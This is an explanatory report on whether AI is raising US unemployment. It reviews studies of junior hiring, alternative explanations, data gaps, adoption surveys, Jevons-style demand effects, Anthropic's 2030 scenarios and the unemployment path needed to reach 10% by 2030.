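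One result from Frank and colleagues points away from AI. They used university course descriptions to identify graduates whose courses taught more of the skills that language models can perform. After ChatGPT's release, these graduates found their first jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations were paid more. If AI were replacing these skills, one would expect the opposite. However, the pay figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the analysis excludes anyone who found no job within three years of graduating.

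Government policy affects some graduates' job prospects more than technology does. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* points out that federal hiring freezes and delayed grants at science agencies would affect most new PhDs more than layoffs at Meta would. These effects should appear mainly among scientists and would do little to explain a decline in junior accountants or customer service staff.

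### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, so firms that went remote may prefer people who already know the job. If so, junior hiring in occupations that people can do from home should have started falling in 2020 or 2021 and stayed down.

Remote work is the hardest alternative to separate from AI, because many of the same occupations are exposed to both. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes research by Lambert and Schindler covering job advertisements and new hires in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found that remote work explained falling entry-level employment better than AI did. In their data, the correlation between jobs that people can do remotely and jobs that AI can do was 0.7, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

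Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as payroll records allowed and still found that higher AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. They measured juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating that a data company assigns to each job. That difference may explain part of the disagreement.

Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because they have fairly high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home. In the payroll data, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations like these, which remote work cannot explain.

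Remote work and AI are also not entirely separate causes. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) relates firms' remote hiring in the pandemic to how often their later job advertisements mention generative AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports an earlier estimate by Schubert that a 10-point larger shift to remote work led to a 0.4-point larger rise in such mentions. When a firm writes down its procedures for remote staff, it also makes them easier to hand over to AI. Adjusting for remote work may therefore remove part of AI's effect too.

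Offshoring is easier to test, because if US firms were sending junior coding jobs abroad, hiring there should rise as it falls at home. Raymond and Dillon looked at India, the main offshore engineering base for the firms they studied, and found no shift in hiring toward it after firms adopted Copilot. If anything, hiring slowed slightly more in India. Firms may still be offshoring for other reasons, but AI tools are unlikely to be moving the missing junior jobs overseas.

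### Why careful studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study measured.

| Study | Outcome | Who | Main result | Ties to AI or data companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment rate | Most exposed quarter of workers | No detectable relative rise | Anthropic employees |
| Frank and colleagues | Share drawing unemployment benefits | All ages, 22 occupation groups | Relative rise began before ChatGPT | Some at Microsoft and Revelio Labs |
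| Tucker | Employment | Ages 22 to 24 | Down 12% in the most exposed industries | None |
| Crane and Soto | Employment | Coders of all ages | Growth about 3 points a year lower | None |
| Raymond and Dillon | Hiring | Junior software engineers at adopting firms | Down about 40% | One at Microsoft |
| Borri and colleagues | Job advertisements | Listed companies | Growth 4.7% lower per standard deviation of exposure | Data from OpenRouter |

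Hiring can fall by 40% in a small group while unemployment stays flat across a quarter of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up only about one in thirteen workers, and not everyone who misses out on an AI-exposed job becomes unemployed. So the Anthropic result is consistent with the others and doesn't prove that AI has had no effect on jobs.

The exposure scores are a more troubling source of disagreement. Crane and Soto compared the score the Stanford team uses, which rates what AI could do, with one based on actual Claude conversations. They put about a fifth of all employment in the top group under each score, but only about half of the jobs in one top group were also in the other. The two scores match for programmers, so this problem affects studies of coding least.

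Changing the source of usage data can change the groups even more. *Who Uses AI* (2026) rebuilt the exposed group from Massenkoff and McCrory's study using raw counts of consumer conversations with Claude. Only about a fifth of all the occupations that appeared in either version appeared in both.

Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI or labor data, and those companies have an interest in the answer. Raymond and Dillon nevertheless found that a Microsoft product sharply reduced junior hiring, which an AI company might prefer not to hear, and Anthropic's economists published a result that is in tension with their own chief executive's warnings. The bigger concern is that only GitHub has the records behind the best study of adopting firms, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

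### What federal data can't show

A good test of AI's effect needs data on workers' ages, their occupations and whether their employers use AI. No federal source records all three for enough people. The household survey has too few respondents in any one junior job and doesn't record whether their employers use AI. The payroll records that Tucker used include age and industry but not occupation. The Census Bureau surveys employers about AI use but not about individual workers.

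The household survey has had other problems lately. It has no figures for October 2025, so Crane and Soto filled the gap using the months on either side. It also showed employment growing by just 0.3% from March 2023 to March 2024, while the payroll survey showed 1.2%. They write that without a correction for this difference, employment growth in many occupations would wrongly appear to have slowed after the pandemic. A separate federal survey counts jobs by occupation more accurately, but it averages three years of answers, which makes it too slow to track a technology that changes in months.

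Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues that jobs created by new technologies can be hard to identify in standard data. Until statisticians give such a job its own code, they count it under an older title or a catch-all category, which makes jobs lost to AI easier to find than jobs AI creates.

Some improvements to the data would need no new survey. California already publishes benefit claims by AI exposure, education, industry and region, while the federal report that Frank and colleagues used divides claimants into only 22 occupation groups. If other states did the same as California, researchers could check whether the rise in claims among California's educated workers is a national pattern or a Bay Area one. The Census Bureau could also link its employer survey to payroll records, so that researchers could follow young workers at firms that use AI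 and firms that don't.

Raymond and Dillon suggest repeating their method. Software companies sell most new AI products through existing contracts with fixed review dates, so every major release creates another natural experiment. To study these experiments, researchers would need AI companies, including Anthropic, to share records of which employers bought their products and when.

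## Why unemployment has stayed low and what could take it to 10%

AI has reduced junior hiring at some firms, yet US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026. Most businesses still don't use AI, and those that do rarely find it can do a whole job. Where AI makes output cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and some industries are adding jobs for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Whether unemployment stays low depends on how much these conditions change as AI improves and spreads.

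### Most businesses do not use AI yet

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any part of their operations in the previous two weeks. In the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the growth, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) notes that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 18% when the question changed.

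Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. If the ratio between those two shares still holds, firms that use AI now account for about 44% of employment.

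Other measures of adoption are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure comes from Ramp, a company card provider whose customers may be quicker to buy software than the average business. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

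Employment depends more on how much work AI does than on how many firms have tried it. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), assumes that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. On these figures, AI was used in 1.4% of all work, too little to have changed national unemployment much.

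Most employers also report that AI has not changed their total employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses about AI's effect on their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, as Tabarrok reports. Two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI, slightly more of them reported an effect. But these percentages count businesses rather than jobs, so a business that cuts 5,000 positions has the same weight as one that adds a single position.

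AI adoption will probably keep rising gradually over the next few months. In Goldman Sachs's note, 25.0% of workplaces already use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The second figure includes the first, so it implies growth of about three percentage points. Such plans have been fairly reliable. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use matched that figure by the end of June.

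### Tasks that AI leaves to people

Anthropic's Peter McCrory doesn't think low adoption fully explains why unemployment has stayed low. In a July 2026 essay, much of which the host reads aloud in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), he notes that 40% of firms in the information sector use AI. That sector produces 5.5% of GDP, so he would expect some visible effect on the economy by now. He sees one in productivity, which grew 2.0% a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with 1.6% in the four years before the pandemic, but he sees none in unemployment.

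He says this is because AI mostly makes skilled people more productive instead of replacing them. Its abilities are uneven, so it can draft a complex financial model and then make a mistake that only an expert would notice. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no occupation in the government's O*NET database for which Claude handles every task. Some of the remaining tasks require meeting people or handling physical objects.

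Anthropic's usage data give him some support. In seven months of records from the coding agent Claude Code, people typically made the plans and left the implementation to Claude. Those who knew more about the subject succeeded more often and recovered better from Claude's errors. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes his argument that people with six months' experience would not get better results if AI were "good enough on its own".

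These findings show that expertise still matters, but they don't show how many experts an employer needs. Suppose ten paralegals each spend half their time searching documents, and AI takes over the searching. Every paralegal still has tasks that AI can't do, but five people could now do all of them. Whether the other five keep their jobs depends on whether clients want more legal work. The findings are also compatible with Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms adopting GitHub Copilot hired far fewer junior engineers while continuing to hire experienced ones.

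### When cheaper output creates more jobs

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became cheap enough for many new uses. By the same argument, AI can reduce the labor needed for each unit of output and still increase total employment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei used this argument in May 2026, crediting the economist Alex Imas and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

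The result depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Take an accounting firm where AI doubles the number of tax returns each accountant can prepare, and the firm halves its price:

| | Before AI | Demand grows strongly | Demand grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns per accountant | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Price per return | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| Returns sold | 10,000 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
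| Total spending by customers | $5 million | $6.25 million | $3.5 million |
| Accountants needed | 100 | 125 | 70 |

Customers buy more in both cases, but employment grows only if their total spending rises. In economists' terms, the price elasticity of demand, ε, has to be above 1. If output per worker rises by a factor g and the price falls in proportion, then

employment after ÷ employment before = g^(ε − 1)

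In Amodei's example, AI does 90% of a job and people spend all their time on the other 10%. Each person then produces ten times as much, so employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that they would buy about 3.2 times as much and 68% of the jobs would be lost. The argument also fails if the firm keeps its price at $500 and takes the savings as profit, because it would then sell the same 10,000 returns with 50 accountants.

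The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect demand to grow, but not enough to prevent a fall in employment. Over three years, they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives' answers deserve more weight because they make the hiring decisions, though nine in ten of them said AI had not yet affected employment or productivity at their firms.

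Korinek and colleagues make a similar assumption, setting the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. If AI doubles the number of contracts a lawyer can review in an hour, demand for reviews rises by about 41% and lawyers spend 29% fewer hours on them, before counting any growth in the wider economy. They note that published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. Customers who pay less for tax returns can spend the savings elsewhere, so jobs lost at accounting firms may reappear in other industries.

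### Hiring in health care and construction

Health care has been one of the strongest sources of new jobs. It added 76,000 in March 2026, up from a recent average of about 29,000 a month, according to *We're Preparing for the Wrong AI Labor Crisis* (Lewarne, 2026). US employers added an average of only 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, so total employment would probably have fallen without health care. White-collar industries have lost about 17,000 jobs a month since April 2023, but health care usually adds more than that.

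Health care has grown even as it has adopted AI. Kent Applied's figures show that 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance use it, a higher share than in the economy as a whole. Much of the care that an ageing population needs is physical work, so AI may reduce the paperwork without reducing the number of nurses and aides that hospitals want.

Building AI also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023. If everyone in those extra jobs would otherwise be unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.2 percentage points higher without them. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of these workers would have been building houses or factories instead.

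Displaced office workers would not find it easy to move into either industry. Korinek and colleagues looked at unemployed people from management, professional, sales and office jobs who found work between 2010 and 2019. Only 19% moved outside these fields, into occupations such as construction or personal care. Among managers and professionals the share was 10%. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the data centers are finished, and a sudden drop in AI investment would end them sooner.

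### McCrory's forecast and the argument from speed

McCrory expects AI to get much better, yet he forecast that it would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027. He describes two developments that could change his view. AI agents might learn to do long, valuable projects on their own so well that human expertise no longer improves the result. AI might also automate innovation, including the development of better AI, which could speed up growth and displacement far beyond anything in the current data.

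Even then, McCrory thinks some essential tasks, which he calls "weak links", could remain difficult to automate. If a drug company can design a thousand medicines in a day but each one needs years of trials in patients, the trials limit its output. Weak links could keep workers' share of national income high even while AI automates almost everything else.

McCrory's forecast is hard to test. He ruled out a noticeable rise in unemployment caused by AI, so if the rate reached 5% next summer, economists would have to agree on the cause before they could judge whether he was wrong. He also didn't specify how capable agents would have to be, and the rapid growth in their use doesn't show that they need less supervision.

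The main argument against relying on these offsets is that they take time. Lichtenberg points out that markets and workers need time to adjust before the Jevons effect occurs, while Amodei says AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Amodei as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully balancing the losses. Early in 2026, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that past technologies had eventually created enough jobs but added, "This may be different", as quoted in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

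The accounting firm shows why speed matters. Suppose its productivity doubles at once, but sales grow by only 3,000 returns a year on their way to 25,000. After a year, the firm sells 13,000 returns and needs 65 accountants instead of 100. It doesn't need 100 again until the fourth year. The Jevons argument holds in the long run, but 35 people have lost their jobs in the meantime, and if productivity doubled again in the third year, the firm might never get back to 100 accountants.

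So far, AI's capabilities have advanced much faster than employers have adopted it. If the share of businesses using AI keeps growing at the past year's pace, it will reach half around the end of 2029. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR that AI won't have an economic impact if "the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026). His team's model shows how quickly use would have to grow for unemployment to pass 10%.

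### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In the model, published in September 2026, AI can directly affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of workers, and not jobs such as electrician or cook. Its five assumptions about AI are how many tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much more productive it makes them, how often it does the work outright, and how many new tasks it creates for people.

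The calculation is easiest to follow in the middle scenario, called substantial change:

1. By 2030 AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks, and people use it for 40% of the work in them. It therefore has a part in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all work.
2. On that work, the cost of each task falls by 0.45 in logarithms, equal to a productivity gain of about 57%. Labor's share of the economy is 60%, so overall productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.
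3. AI does three quarters of the 12% outright. For every four tasks it takes over, one new task appears for cognitive workers, so they lose tasks equal to about 7% of all work.
4. Employers need fewer cognitive workers. Pay adjusts slowly, closing half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed in a year. Until then, employers don't replace some of the people who quit, and they lay off others if that isn't enough.
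5. Displaced workers look for jobs, mostly in the other occupations. The search is slow because a software engineer can't immediately become an electrician, and unemployment rises while they look.

The other two scenarios change the assumptions about AI and about how hard it is to switch occupations. All results are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
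| Use of AI in those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

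In the extreme scenario, growth would be faster and unemployment higher than Amodei mentioned in his Davos warning. With today's labor force, there would be about 22 million fewer cognitive jobs. Roughly 8 million more people would work in other occupations, and 14 million more would be unemployed. Cognitive workers' pay would be 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations would be about a third higher.

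In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4%, within the range Amodei gave, but unemployment reaches only 4.6%. In this model, then, GDP growth of 5% would not be a sign that the 10% unemployment he also predicted was close. Cognitive employment falls by 3.9%, which is small enough for employers to manage mostly by not replacing people who leave.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and name none as most likely. They write that the data can't yet rule out any of them, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The next year or two could show which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But the extreme scenario requires much faster growth in AI's share of all work, from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later, which means doubling about every nine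 and a half months.

### Criticism of the model

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss the idea of double-digit GDP growth within the decade. Their objection raises doubts about the extreme scenario because Korinek and colleagues base their assumption about the supply of capital on Moll's work. GDP in that scenario ends up between 21% and 43% higher than without AI, depending on how quickly companies can build data centers and other capital.

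Slower growth might not protect workers. Korinek and colleagues also tested a case in which AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90% of the work it touches, it creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. In that case, GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay was lower. Moll and Imas's criticism therefore weakens the case for the growth Amodei described more than the case for his fears about workers.

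Unemployment depends even more on how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive workers' pay could fall immediately, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would reach 15.2%. The same advance in AI could therefore leave unemployment below its current level or push it above any peak since 1948, and economists disagree on how quickly pay would fall.

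The model also can't reproduce the main effect seen so far. New workers enter each group in proportion to its size, so there is no group of graduates whom employers have stopped hiring. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a job looks for another, which makes its unemployment rate too high because some would retire or return to college.

The model also leaves out recessions, which can make its unemployment estimates too low. In the model, displaced workers' spending cuts don't put other people out of work, and there are no financial crises. The 2007 to 2009 recession added 5.6 points to the unemployment rate. A similar increase, plus the 0.8 points that AI adds in the substantial scenario, would take unemployment from today's 4.0% to 10.4%. This is a more familiar route to 10% than the extreme scenario, but GDP would be shrinking for much of it, whereas Amodei described high unemployment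 alongside growing GDP in Davos.

### What forecasters expect

Mainstream forecasts are far below 10%. Bill Adams, for example, forecast a rate below 4% in 2027. Lewarne wrote that the 4.3% rate in March was close to the Federal Reserve's estimate of normal long-run unemployment and to the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the next decade, so neither institution was expecting AI to cause a large and lasting rise.

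Company executives are only slightly more pessimistic. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect employment at their own firms to fall by 0.7%. A fall of that size across the US would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs, and unemployment would rise to about 4.7% if nobody affected found other work.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. They then put each person's answers into the model.

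| Source | Expected unemployment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Below 4%, if job growth continues | 2027 |
| McCrory | No noticeable rise due to AI | July 2027 |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Up to about 4.7%, calculated from expected job cuts | Early 2029 |
| US adults surveyed by Korinek and colleagues | 4.6%; middle half of results from 4% to 6% | Start of 2030 |
| Congressional Budget Office, as described in spring 2026 | Close to 4.3% | The next decade |
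| Amodei, as paraphrased in May 2025 | Could reach 10 to 20% | By May 2030 |

The agreement among the lower forecasts offers limited reassurance, because forecasters rarely predict recessions. In late 2007, Federal Reserve policymakers expected unemployment of just under 5% in 2009, but it reached 10%. Official projections also give the outcome forecasters consider most likely, whereas Amodei was describing a risk. An economist could expect 4.3% unemployment in 2030 and still see a one in ten chance of 10%.

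### The pace needed to reach 10%

Going from 4.0% in November 2026 to 10% in May 2030 means rising 6 points in 42 months:

6 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.14 percentage points a month

Unemployment rose faster than that in the 29 months to October 2009, by about 0.19 points a month. In the worst 18 months, from April 2008, it rose by about 0.28 points a month. So the required rise would be slower than in the Great Recession, but it would have to last more than a year longer.

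Weaker hiring alone could produce this rise. If the labor force stayed constant, employment would have to shrink by about 244,000 a month instead of growing by 71,000. The difference, about 315,000 jobs a month, is 6% of the people employers hired in October. Hiring would have to fall by more than that, because people quit less often when jobs are scarce.

A steady rise would soon be visible even in a noisy survey. The rate would be about 4.9% in May 2027 and 5.7% in November 2027. If the increase starts later, it has to be faster:

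| Unemployment still 4.0% in | Months left until May 2030 | Rise needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 42 | 0.14 points |
| July 2027 | 34 | 0.18 points |
| November 2027 | 30 | 0.20 points |
| November 2028 | 18 | 0.33 points |

If McCrory is right and the rate is still 4.0% in July 2027, reaching Amodei's lower figure would require a rise almost as fast as in the 2007 to 2009 recession. Reaching it by November 2028 would require a faster rise than in the worst 18 months of that recession. The extreme scenario is similarly fast. If nearly all of its 8-point rise came in 2028 and 2029, unemployment would rise by about a third of a point a month for two years, while the economy grew faster than in any year of the past eight decades.
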